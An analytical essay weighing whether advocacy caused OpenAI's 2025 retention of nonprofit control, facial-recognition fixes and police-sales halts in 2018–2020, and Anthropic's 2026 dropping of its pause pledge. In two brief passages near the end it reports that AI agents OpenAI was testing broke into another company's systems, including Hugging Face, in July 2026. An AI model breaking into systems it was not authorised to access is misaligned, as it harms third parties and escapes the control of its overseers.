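OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and was entitled to any profits above a cap on investors' returns.

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have done charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The plan would also have taken safety oversight away from the nonprofit's directors, who had a legal duty to the mission.

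On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would keep control after all. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the revised plan kept the other main steps of the original. The company then negotiated with the two states until late October, when both agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

| | December 2024 plan | Announcement of 5 May 2025 | October 2025 terms |
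|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | That of a minority shareholder | Control, without details | Appoints the directors and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | Directors could weigh profit against the mission | Directors could weigh profit against the mission | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Power to halt a release | None for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | The nonprofit's safety committee has it |
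| Cap on investors' returns | Removal reportedly planned | Removed | Removed |
| Nonprofit's stake | About $30 billion, according to press reports | "Large", with no figure | About $130 billion |

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the safety terms in the most detail. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and must publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission.

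### Whether advocacy moved the attorneys general

A coalition of advocacy groups petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April 2025. The same month, the attorneys general of California and Delaware received the open letter "Not For Private Gain", and former OpenAI employees were among those asking them to block OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI announced that it would keep nonprofit control 26 days after the coalition's petition.

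Both offices were already investigating by then. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024 "in reaction to news" of the plan (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The Markup (2025) reported in January that Bonta had asked OpenAI how it would transfer the nonprofit's assets, as part of an "ongoing investigation". In October 2025, he told Fortune (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which would mean it started before Delaware did, though he may have been rounding.

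The claim that the April petitions started the inquiries therefore fails a hoop test. OpenAI's plan caused both the petitions and the inquiries. An earlier letter from an advocacy group could still have prompted one of the inquiries, but it would have to predate October 2024 to explain Delaware's, and Jennings mentions only the news.

The petitions may instead have influenced what the officials demanded. According to ProMarket (2025), one letter to the attorneys general argued that the plan threatened OpenAI's founding purpose and would remove the safeguards that protected it. Jennings says that from the start of her review she wanted to prioritize the safety mission, keep the nonprofit in control and get it a fair deal. These aims closely match the campaigners' arguments, but this is weak evidence of influence because Delaware law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries,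 here "all of humanity", and almost any lawyer in that position would have raised the same points. She also gave this account after the fact, so a list of her office's demands from the winter of 2024 would be better evidence.

The officials' position only partly matched the campaigners'. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, the group behind the open letter, regrets that the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI and its claim on profits above the cap. Directors must consider only the mission when making some decisions, and the group wanted that rule to cover others, such as lobbying. It says the final terms addressed many, but far from all, of the concerns in a second letter it sent on 12 May.

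The campaigners may have mattered most by making it harder for the officials to settle for less. Bonta approved the restructuring after "a heavy lobbying campaign", according to the Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025), and Not For Private Gain thanked both offices for their work "in the face of tremendous pressure". California's agreement opens by praising OpenAI for creating thousands of jobs, and its first term keeps the company's headquarters in the state. An elected official worried about losing a large employer might accept a weak deal if nobody is paying attention. The petitions could plausibly have helped by drawing attention to the deal, but this would leave little evidence, because officials rarely write down that they held firm for fear of criticism.

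### Whether the attorneys general moved OpenAI

OpenAI said in May that it had made its decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and holding "constructive dialogue" with the two offices. Jennings's office says that the reversal followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Both had reasons to credit the offices, since OpenAI still needed their consent and Jennings had an achievement to claim. But OpenAI was also admitting that it had retreated from a plan it had published four months earlier, and the two sides agree on what happened.

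The officials also had the power to make OpenAI change its plan. Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the final plan, which implies that it might have gone to court if the talks had failed. A legal challenge could have delayed the restructuring for months, even if OpenAI had eventually won.

"Civic leaders" is harder to interpret. The phrase could include the petitioners, but OpenAI had just appointed a commission to advise on the nonprofit's future work and may have meant people it had chosen to consult. In a letter to Bonta on 15 May defending its revised plan, OpenAI (2025) said the coalition's petition contained "serious misconceptions". The letter makes it less likely, though still possible, that OpenAI meant to include the petitioners when it thanked civic leaders.

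The October terms are better evidence of the officials' influence than either side's account of what happened in May. Jennings made them a condition of her decision not to object, and OpenAI signed California's version. In May, OpenAI had described a corporation that would consider both its shareholders and the mission. The rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions came later, while OpenAI was negotiating with the two offices. OpenAI also probably would not have offered to give a regulator 21 days' notice before changing its mission unless the regulator had asked.

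Some of the terms preserved existing powers. The safety committee's authority came from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, before Delaware opened its review. Under California's agreement, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. Still, the December plan would probably have taken this power away from the nonprofit, and the agreement makes the power harder for OpenAI to remove later.

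### Musk, former employees and investors

Elon Musk put pressure on OpenAI through a 2024 lawsuit over its move towards a for-profit structure and a $97.4 billion takeover offer in February 2025 from a consortium led by his company xAI. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report of 17 February that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit. According to the newspaper, companies often use such powers to protect their founders' position, and one possible motive was to fend off an unwanted bid.

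Defense against Musk's takeover bid is the most serious rival explanation for the reversal. The report came seven weeks before the April petition, and it suggests that OpenAI's leaders had a selfish reason to let the nonprofit choose the corporation's directors. If the same people sit on both boards, nonprofit control protects them from a hostile buyer. But the bid doesn't explain the rule on safety decisions or the reports to the public, and both state inquiries had started before the bid. OpenAI may have wanted a structure that would both satisfy the officials and keep Musk out.

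The bid may also have increased the nonprofit's stake. In January 2025, reporters put the stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which valuation they used. The final stake was 26%, worth $130 billion, which valued the whole company at about $500 billion. At that valuation, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth between $45 billion and $95 billion, so the company's growth explains only part of the increase. An offer of $97.4 billion would have made a $30 billion valuation hard to defend, but Jennings had also hired a financial adviser to analyse the deal, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two influences.

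The 12 former employees who filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April were trying to influence a judge, so any effect they had on OpenAI would have worked differently from that of the petitions. OpenAI may have thought it was more likely to lose in court after its own former staff spoke against it. The brief and the petitions came in the same month, so the timing does not help separate their effects.

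Investors seemed to oppose keeping the nonprofit in control. SoftBank had made part of its $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring, which gave OpenAI a strong reason not to risk a deal. OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control anyway would normally suggest that some other pressure was stronger. But The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) cites Altman as saying that SoftBank had reaffirmed by 7 May that it would invest up to $30 billion. Investors may have cared mainly about the cap on their returns, which OpenAI was still removing. If so, OpenAI gave up little by keeping the nonprofit in control, and fairly mild pressure from the officials could have been enough.

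### The probability of the whole chain

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the petitions affected what the attorneys general did. If they did, the analyst puts the probability that the officials then changed OpenAI's decision at 0.9. The probability that the whole route holds is

P(both links) = P(first link) × P(second link | first link) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Each link is more likely than not, but the probability that both hold is only slightly above 0.5. A chain can never be more probable than its least probable link, and each added link lowers the probability unless that link is certain. If the petitions could only have worked by first persuading a senior lawyer in Bonta's office, and the analyst gives that additional link a probability of 0.8, the result falls to 0.43.

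Campaigners can easily overstate the second number. The attorneys general almost certainly influenced OpenAI, but the chain requires the extra pressure that came from the petitions to have made a difference. Suppose the petitions led Bonta to put two more lawyers on the case, and his opposition led OpenAI to back down. If OpenAI would have backed down in response to his January inquiry anyway, the extra lawyers made no difference, so the petitions did not cause the reversal even though both links seem to hold.

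The figures below are illustrative.

| Claim about the petitions | First link | Second link, given the first | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| They started the inquiries | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| They affected the officials' position, and any pressure from the officials counts | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| They affected the officials' position, and only the added pressure counts | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

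The third row is the right one for judging how much credit the campaign deserves for the reversal. The 0.54 figure is justified only if there is reason to think that OpenAI would have resisted the officials as they were before April.

The arithmetic also shows where more evidence would help most. In the second row, proving beyond doubt that the officials moved OpenAI would raise the result only from 0.54 to 0.60, whereas raising the first link from 0.6 to 0.8 would bring it to 0.72. The most useful documents are therefore in the attorneys general's offices, where drafts from March and May 2025 would show whether their demands changed after the letters arrived.

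Advocacy could also have reached OpenAI directly, as the phrase "civic leaders" suggests. If that route had an independent probability of 0.2, the chance that at least one route worked would be 1 − (0.46 × 0.8), or about 0.63. Independence is doubtful, because a letter that impressed the officials would probably have worried OpenAI too.

### What the 2026 trial disclosed

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026. Like the New Mexico case against Meta, it seemed likely to reveal internal messages, in this case about OpenAI's reversal. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 30 April, Musk's lawyers accidentally opened the way for evidence about his takeover offer by failing to object to a document.

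According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, later testified that the offer was surprising and that the board had rejected it because no one person should control the mission. His testimony confirms that, two months before the April petitions, the directors were thinking about who would control OpenAI. It does not show that this concern led them to keep the nonprofit in charge.

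Neither Lopatto's live notes nor the testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain explains why the board changed its plan in May 2025. The omission is weak evidence for any of the explanations, because OpenAI won on the ground that Musk had sued too late, so neither side needed to prove what had persuaded the board. KTVU reports that OpenAI's lawyers mentioned the two attorneys general in their closing argument to show that the company was under public oversight. OpenAI therefore benefits from presenting the officials as effective, which is another reason to treat its thanks to them with some caution.

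### How much control the nonprofit kept

Critics doubted from the start that OpenAI had given up much. *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025), an online commentary, appeared two days after the announcement. Not For Private Gain later made the case in detail. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled how the for-profit was run. It now appoints the corporation's directors and oversees safety decisions, but has little say over the rest of the business. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they would be overseeing themselves. Other shareholders can also remove the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

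Not For Private Gain still called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December plan. How much the officials achieved depends on the comparison. The nonprofit kept important powers that it would have lost under the December plan, but compared with the structure before 2025, OpenAI got most of what it wanted, including uncapped returns for investors. The right comparison is with what OpenAI would have done without the officials, which may have been neither the December plan nor the earlier structure. If OpenAI was already considering special powers for the nonprofit in February, it might have softened the December plan by itself. The officials would then deserve less credit for the nonprofit's power to appoint directors than for the rules on safety.

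The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is Kolter's trial testimony. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. But Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that details of when and why the delays happened are missing. The committee had the same authority before the settlement, so some of the delays may have happened before the settlement and had nothing to do with the attorneys general.

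Taylor's testimony was less encouraging. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. OpenAI had also not named a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, which the agreements require by late October. It was also unclear whether anyone had told the safety committee about the warning signs before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

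OpenAI's first annual report on its mission is due this autumn. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to state in the report when and how the committee has used its powers. If the report gives dates, outsiders will be able to check whether the committee has intervened since the settlement and whether OpenAI did what the committee asked.

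## Facial recognition audits and sales bans, 2018–2020

Two audits of face-analysis software provide a reasonably good comparison group, which the cases from 2024 and 2025 lacked. In February 2018, researchers publicly named three companies whose software often misclassified darker-skinned women. In a second audit that August, researchers compared those three with two companies that the first audit had not named. Campaigners used the results to argue against selling facial recognition to police, and in June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on it within four days of one another. By then all three had faced the campaign and the protests after George Floyd's murder, so the June decisions lack a comparison group as good as the one for the audits.

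### The first audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type. In two test sets that researchers commonly used, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so software could score well on them while failing on darker faces.

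The two researchers ran the portraits through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its product as Face++. These were the error rates in the spring of 2017:

| Company | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

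Poor photographs could have produced this pattern, since the European portraits were generally sharper. The researchers therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, because these were good and covered a wide range of skin types. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times covered the study on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three. Security researchers often report software flaws to a company first, so that it can fix them before the public hears of them. This procedure also gives an analyst the exact day the criticism reached each company, which the account of Reuters' questions to Meta lacks.

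### Two companies that nobody had named

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Change in points | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 | 1.6% |
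| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown | 8.7% |

In 2018, the unnamed companies' software performed much as the named companies' had in 2017. If the whole industry had been solving the problem at the same pace, software from Amazon, one of the unnamed companies, should have improved too. This suggests that naming companies led them to fix their products, or at least to fix them sooner.

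With only five companies, some of this could be luck. If naming had no effect, the three named companies would still have had the three lowest error rates on darker women one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three companies out of five. The improvement may also have been less targeted than it looks. Error rates for lighter men barely changed, but they were already close to zero, so a general upgrade would also have helped darker women most.

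The missing 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos are a more serious gap, because either company might have improved a great deal from a worse starting point. IBM improved the least of the three named companies, by 17.7 points. To match it, Amazon would have needed a starting error rate of about 49%, which is no better than random guessing. Kairos would have needed to start at about 40%, which is worse than any of the named companies but possible. So Amazon very probably improved less than the named companies did, while for Kairos the question is open.

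The companies also differed in size. Kairos may have lacked the money or data to improve quickly, but Amazon was comparable to Microsoft and IBM in staff and revenue. Amazon's managers may have cared less about this kind of error, so being named might have influenced them less than it did the others.

The unnamed companies were also under pressure. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because its chief executive had publicly engaged with the first audit, and Amazon because it was promoting its software to police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was already attacking Amazon for this. If the first audit had already pushed Kairos to improve, the comparison understates the effect of public criticism. It measures the effect of being named in the first audit while the rest of the industry could read about it.

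### Replies and release dates

The named companies may already have been planning their upgrades. IBM released its new version on 23 February 2018, 66 days after the researchers' notice. Microsoft released its version on 26 June, after 189 days, and Face++ followed a day later. Face++ could not have rebuilt its product overnight to match Microsoft, so the one-day gap is not evidence that one copied the other.

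IBM retrained its model in nine weeks. It may have hurried to meet a critic's deadline, or it may have had an upgrade nearly ready in December. The improvement was also smaller than IBM claimed. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, compared with 17% in the August retest. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

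Microsoft's announcement is closer to a smoking gun. BGR quotes the company's blog post as saying the upgrade "addresses recent concerns" that facial recognition software worked best on lighter-skinned men and worst on darker-skinned women. That was Buolamwini and Gebru's central finding, and a company describing a routine upgrade would have had little reason to mention it. Microsoft said it had cut errors on darker-skinned people by up to 20 times, and blamed such errors across the industry on unrepresentative training data. In the retest, its error rate on darker-skinned women was about fourteen times lower, which is roughly consistent with the claimed improvement.

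Slight evidence suggests that Microsoft was already moving toward a fix on its own. On 4 December 2017, fifteen days before the researchers sent their notice, Roach published a post on Microsoft's blog about company researchers studying how to train AI systems to reflect the real world. The post shows that people at the company were thinking about skewed data, but not that the team selling face analysis had planned a new version. Gebru worked for Microsoft Research when the paper came out, so the company may have heard about the problem from one of its own employees before the formal notice.

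Microsoft also faced criticism that June over a contract with the US immigration agency ICE. PCMag's *Microsoft tweaks facial-recognition tech to combat bias* (2018) notes that the announcement came amid fears about surveillance and did not address them. The criticism could have made good news about facial recognition welcome that week, but it doesn't explain the upgrade itself well, because the critics objected to who used the software, not to its errors.

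### What happened when Amazon was named

Raji and Buolamwini named Amazon when they published their results in January 2019, which allowed a second comparison. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Company | Already named in an audit of gender labels | Gap on gender | Gap on age |
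|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, February 2018 | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | Yes, January 2019 | 0.50 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | No | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Amazon's gap had been 31.4 points fourteen months earlier. The two tests used different photographs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Clarifai's large gap shows that the celebrity test was hard enough to reveal a problem. Amazon's software improved only after an audit had named Amazon too. This timing is better evidence than the first comparison alone, because a fixed difference between Amazon and the other companies is now a less likely explanation.

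No audit had covered age, so each company's results on age can be compared with its own results on gender. Microsoft and Amazon had the money and skill to close the gender gap but still had very large gaps on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only what auditors have publicly tested. Part of the difference is probably because guessing a person's age to within eight years is harder than choosing between two gender labels.

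Buolamwini and Gebru had an interest in showing that their audits worked, and at least one of them contributed to each of the three studies. But the products were on sale, so a sceptic could repeat the tests.

We still do not know how many companies would have improved without being named, so we cannot calculate the probability of necessity from these studies. Clarifai still had a 19-point gap 20 months after the first audit became public, although anyone in the industry could by then have read how to test for one. This gives some idea of how long a company might have waited.

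### The campaign against police sales

More accurate gender labels did little for the people most worried about the technology, because police use facial recognition to identify people, which is a different task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that, when comparing two photographs, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Even accurate software could help police track people, so campaigners asked for an end to sales.

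The ACLU and other civil rights groups wrote to Amazon in May 2018 about Rekognition, its face-recognition service. That July, an ACLU test of Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots, according to Axios' *AI stumbles in the spotlight* (2018). Amazon disputed the test's method. Wood (2018), in *Thoughts on machine learning accuracy*, replied for the company that police should accept only matches with a confidence of at least 99%. Customers could still buy Rekognition and ignore this advice.

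*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), given to a congressional committee in May 2019, describes how far the opposition had spread. Shareholders, AI researchers and the Congressional Black Caucus had written to Amazon, its employees had protested, and San Francisco had just banned city agencies from using the technology. The shareholders' letter cited Gender Shades, so the audits had contributed directly to the campaign. Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police adoption until lawmakers had written rules. *Statement of Neema Singh Guliani* (2019) presents the ACLU's testimony at the same hearing. VentureBeat reported that members of both parties supported a moratorium.

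Quach reports in *We listened to more than 3 hours of US Congress testimony* that, during the hearing, Amazon's shareholders voted down a proposal to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement. A year later the company was still selling it, so two years of letters, tests, protests and votes had evidently not been enough to make it stop.

### Four days in June 2020

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against racism in policing spread across the United States. On 8 June, IBM told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition. On 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law.

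The three decisions differed in how much each company had to change. IBM gave up a whole product, though that product had ranked last among those of the named companies in the retest. Microsoft said it was not selling to police departments, so its promise restricted future sales more than current ones. Amazon's decision was the largest reversal, because it had defended its sales to police for two years.

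The protests almost certainly determined when the three companies acted. Nothing else in those two weeks explains why companies with different products and different critics acted together. Congress was also preparing to act, and Amazon gave that as its reason in a statement that did not mention Floyd. But Democrats introduced their policing bill on 8 June because of the protests, so any pressure Amazon felt from Congress was also a result of the protests.

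The companies may also have influenced each other. Once IBM had withdrawn, reporters and campaigners could ask Amazon and Microsoft why they had not. Gender Shades had created a similar rivalry by naming several companies at once. IBM acted first, so it cannot have been copying the others. Amazon could have written its short statement in the two days after IBM's letter, but it could equally have been working on it since the first week of the protests. Amazon's internal emails from 7 and 9 June would show whether the pause was under discussion before IBM acted. Without them, the safest reading is that IBM's letter may have brought Amazon's announcement forward by days or weeks.

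Buolamwini was still campaigning on 9 June, between IBM's announcement and Amazon's, when she spoke in favour of a ban in Boston (*Oral Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2020). A hearing in one city is unlikely to have changed Amazon's policy overnight, and the work of the previous two years is a much more likely cause.

### How the campaign prepared the decision

Facial recognition played no part in Floyd's death. A company that wanted to respond to the protests could have donated money, hired differently or stopped selling police some other product. Executives would see a halt on facial recognition as an answer to racism in policing only if somebody had already connected the two, as the auditors and campaigners had. They had measured higher error rates on darker faces, publicised them, and told Congress what those errors meant for people police already stopped more often. At the 2019 hearing,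 lawmakers had also discussed the use of facial recognition at the protests after police killed Freddie Gray in Baltimore.

Campaigners had also made a specific demand. A year earlier, Buolamwini had requested something close to a pause on police use until Congress writes rules, and both Amazon and Microsoft adopted a version of that pause. The similarity suggests that campaigners shaped the companies' decisions but doesn't prove it, because Microsoft had been calling for regulation since 2018, and a pause is an obvious compromise for a company that does not want to give up a product. Still, executives who have to respond within days tend to choose from the options they already know, and by June 2020 Amazon's executives had spent two years rejecting this one and knew exactly what it involved.

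An illustration shows why it is so hard to divide the credit. Suppose these were the chances that Amazon would halt police sales in a given fortnight:

| | No mass protests | Mass protests |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier campaign | Almost 0% | 2% |
| Two years of campaigning | 2% | 60% |

The chance of a halt falls from 60% to 2% if we remove either the campaign or the protests. Each therefore seems responsible for about 97% of the result, and the two shares add up to far more than 100%. A campaigner who says the halt would not have happened without the ACLU and a historian who says it would not have happened without the protests can both be right.

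Amazon went about 52 fortnights between the coalition's letter and Floyd's murder without halting sales. If the chance of a halt had been 2% each fortnight, a run that long would happen about 35% of the time, so 2% is reasonable and 10% would be much too high. Nobody can similarly check the estimated chance of a halt with protests but no campaign. If it were 30%, because Amazon would have wanted to distance itself from the police anyway, the campaign would account for only half of the chance of a halt.

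The same combination did not work on every seller. Clearview AI and NEC kept selling facial recognition to police after June 2020, though they had faced the same protests and some of the same critics. But police and other government agencies were Clearview's main customers, while IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made most of their money elsewhere and had well-known brands to protect. Ending sales to police, as the campaign proposed, cost these three companies little but would have ruined a specialist.

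An evaluator judging the campaign against Rekognition in early May 2020 would have seen a defeated shareholder proposal and a company that had not changed its position, and would probably have called the campaign a failure. Five weeks later, the same work looked decisive. Nobody can predict a shock like the one that came in between, so a fair assessment in May would have asked how much a company would need to add to the campaign's demand before acting on it.

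### What became of the halts

In May 2021, Amazon indefinitely extended its one-year pause on police use of Rekognition's face matching. Congress had still not passed the rules Amazon said it was waiting for. The protests had died down by then, so the extension is some evidence that the decision no longer depended on them. In January 2024, the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition. The project did not necessarily break Amazon's promise, because Rekognition can also search images for objects such as weapons, which the pause did not cover.

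IBM's withdrawal was narrower than many people had assumed. In 2023, the company won a UK Home Office contract for a biometrics system that would let police and immigration officers match faces. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 letter, which had ruled out only "general purpose" products.

In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that labels faces by gender, four years after Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of that feature had led the company to make it accurate. Microsoft tightened its rules further in 2024, when it barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

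The halts did not keep facial recognition from government agencies, which could still buy it from other companies. In June 2025, 404 Media reported that US immigration officers were identifying people with a phone app that scans their faces.

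## Changes at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 that coincided with other shocks

Two shocks in 2026 are harder to interpret than the protests of June 2020, which gave an existing campaign an opportunity. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development on the same day that the US defense secretary threatened the company over military use of its AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Afterward, AI employees wrote an open letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic introduced new safety measures.

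The two February events may be unrelated. The July incident may have caused both the letter and the safety measures, in which case the letter may have had no effect of its own. The February change weakened a safety policy, so it is also a check on whether the standard of evidence is applied fairly. It should take evidence as strong to blame the government for that change as to credit a campaign with a good policy.

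### The dropped pledge and the ultimatum

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the central promise of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since 2023 had been to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company will no longer hold back a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one.

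Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances. A spokesperson called the new policy the company's strongest yet on transparency and public accountability. That may be true, but the outcome examined here is the removal of the pledge to pause.

In a separate dispute, the Pentagon wanted leading AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on 15 February. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him an ultimatum. Fortune (2026) put the deadline at 5:01 p.m. that Friday. If Anthropic refused, it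 could lose its $200 million Pentagon contract, and Hegseth could label it a "supply-chain risk", which would force military contractors to cut ties with it.

Some reporters connected the two events. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign" in its headline. In CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco first wrote that a connection was "not clear", then updated the article to cite an unnamed source who called the change "separate and unrelated". Mint repeated the source's claim, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* reports that Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal the same. These denials probably all come from people at the company, so an analyst should count them as one piece of evidence.

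### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

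Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put more weight on competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Mint reported that Anthropic also cited competition and the lack of government rules in a statement to Business Insider.

These reasons may explain why Anthropic wanted a different policy, but they don't explain why it acted in February. The United States had no such federal rules in the summer of 2025 either, and Anthropic already had strong competitors then. The employee who led the rewrite said publicly that the poor outlook for regulation was not new, and that for him the change was mainly about fixing flaws in the policy's design. Pressure from the Pentagon could have influenced the timing, but staff could also have worked on a long document until it was ready.

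### Why the shared date proves little

The claim that the ultimatum caused the new policy fails a hoop test. Anthropic published the policy on the day of the ultimatum, along with a first roadmap and first risk report, and nobody could have written all three in a few hours. TIME had already interviewed Kaplan by then. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) records that the magazine posted its story at 3 p.m. Eastern time. One sentence in CNN's article would put the ultimatum on the Monday, but an extra day would not change the result of the test.

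The employee who led the rewrite said on the day of publication that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, since early 2025. He also said that earlier versions of the RSP had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. Such a warning is useful evidence because Anthropic wrote it before its dispute with the Pentagon, when it had no reason to disguise a concession. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic earlier in 2026, and City AM mentions reports that the changes to safety policy were part of his reason. If so, some staff knew about the changes before they were published. But all of this evidence about timing is testimony, some of it second-hand, and no dated draft has come to light.

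The government could still have influenced the policy more slowly, because the Pentagon and Anthropic had been negotiating for months before the ultimatum. Gizmodo cites a Semafor report that the Pentagon asked in December whether it could use Anthropic's model to shoot down missiles autonomously. That leaves more than two months in which the dispute could have affected a draft.

However, the coincidence of dates does not support this version of the claim. If the pressure worked slowly, we would expect the policy to come out at some point during the dispute, but not specifically on the day of the ultimatum. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic was always going to publish between the start of December and the end of May, and that the dispute ran from the start of December to the end of March. Publication then had a two-thirds chance of falling within the dispute if the Pentagon had no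 influence, and was certain to if it did. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the probability of influence from 50% to only 60%.

The history of the policy also makes the date less remarkable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows a gap of 392 days between the first version and version 2.0, and 497 days between version 2.0 and version 3.0, so version 3.0 was not obviously early. Anthropic then published four smaller revisions between April and July. With revisions this frequent, a policy change close to some political event was always likely.

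### What the Pentagon wanted and what it got

A company that gives in to a threat usually concedes at least part of the demand. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The pledge to pause covered which models Anthropic would train and release, and dropping it gave the military no new permission to use them.

Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's main demand. The Pentagon went ahead with the supply-chain label, and Anthropic challenged it in court, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Anthropic would refuse if it had softened its safety policy to placate the Pentagon, and a 60% chance if the policy change was unconnected to the Pentagon. The refusal then lowers the probability that the Pentagon influenced the policy change from 60% to 33%.

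If the Pentagon won any concession, it was probably over missile defence. According to Semafor, Anthropic was willing to make an exception for it. The Pentagon had asked about missile defence, so such an exception is much more likely than the new RSP to be a result of military pressure.

Anthropic might still have offered the change as a gesture to an administration that disliked safety rules. Several kinds of document would support this:

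- a draft from the autumn that still contained the pledge to pause
- a message that moved the publication date after the Pentagon's threats
- notes from the negotiations in which either side mentioned the RSP

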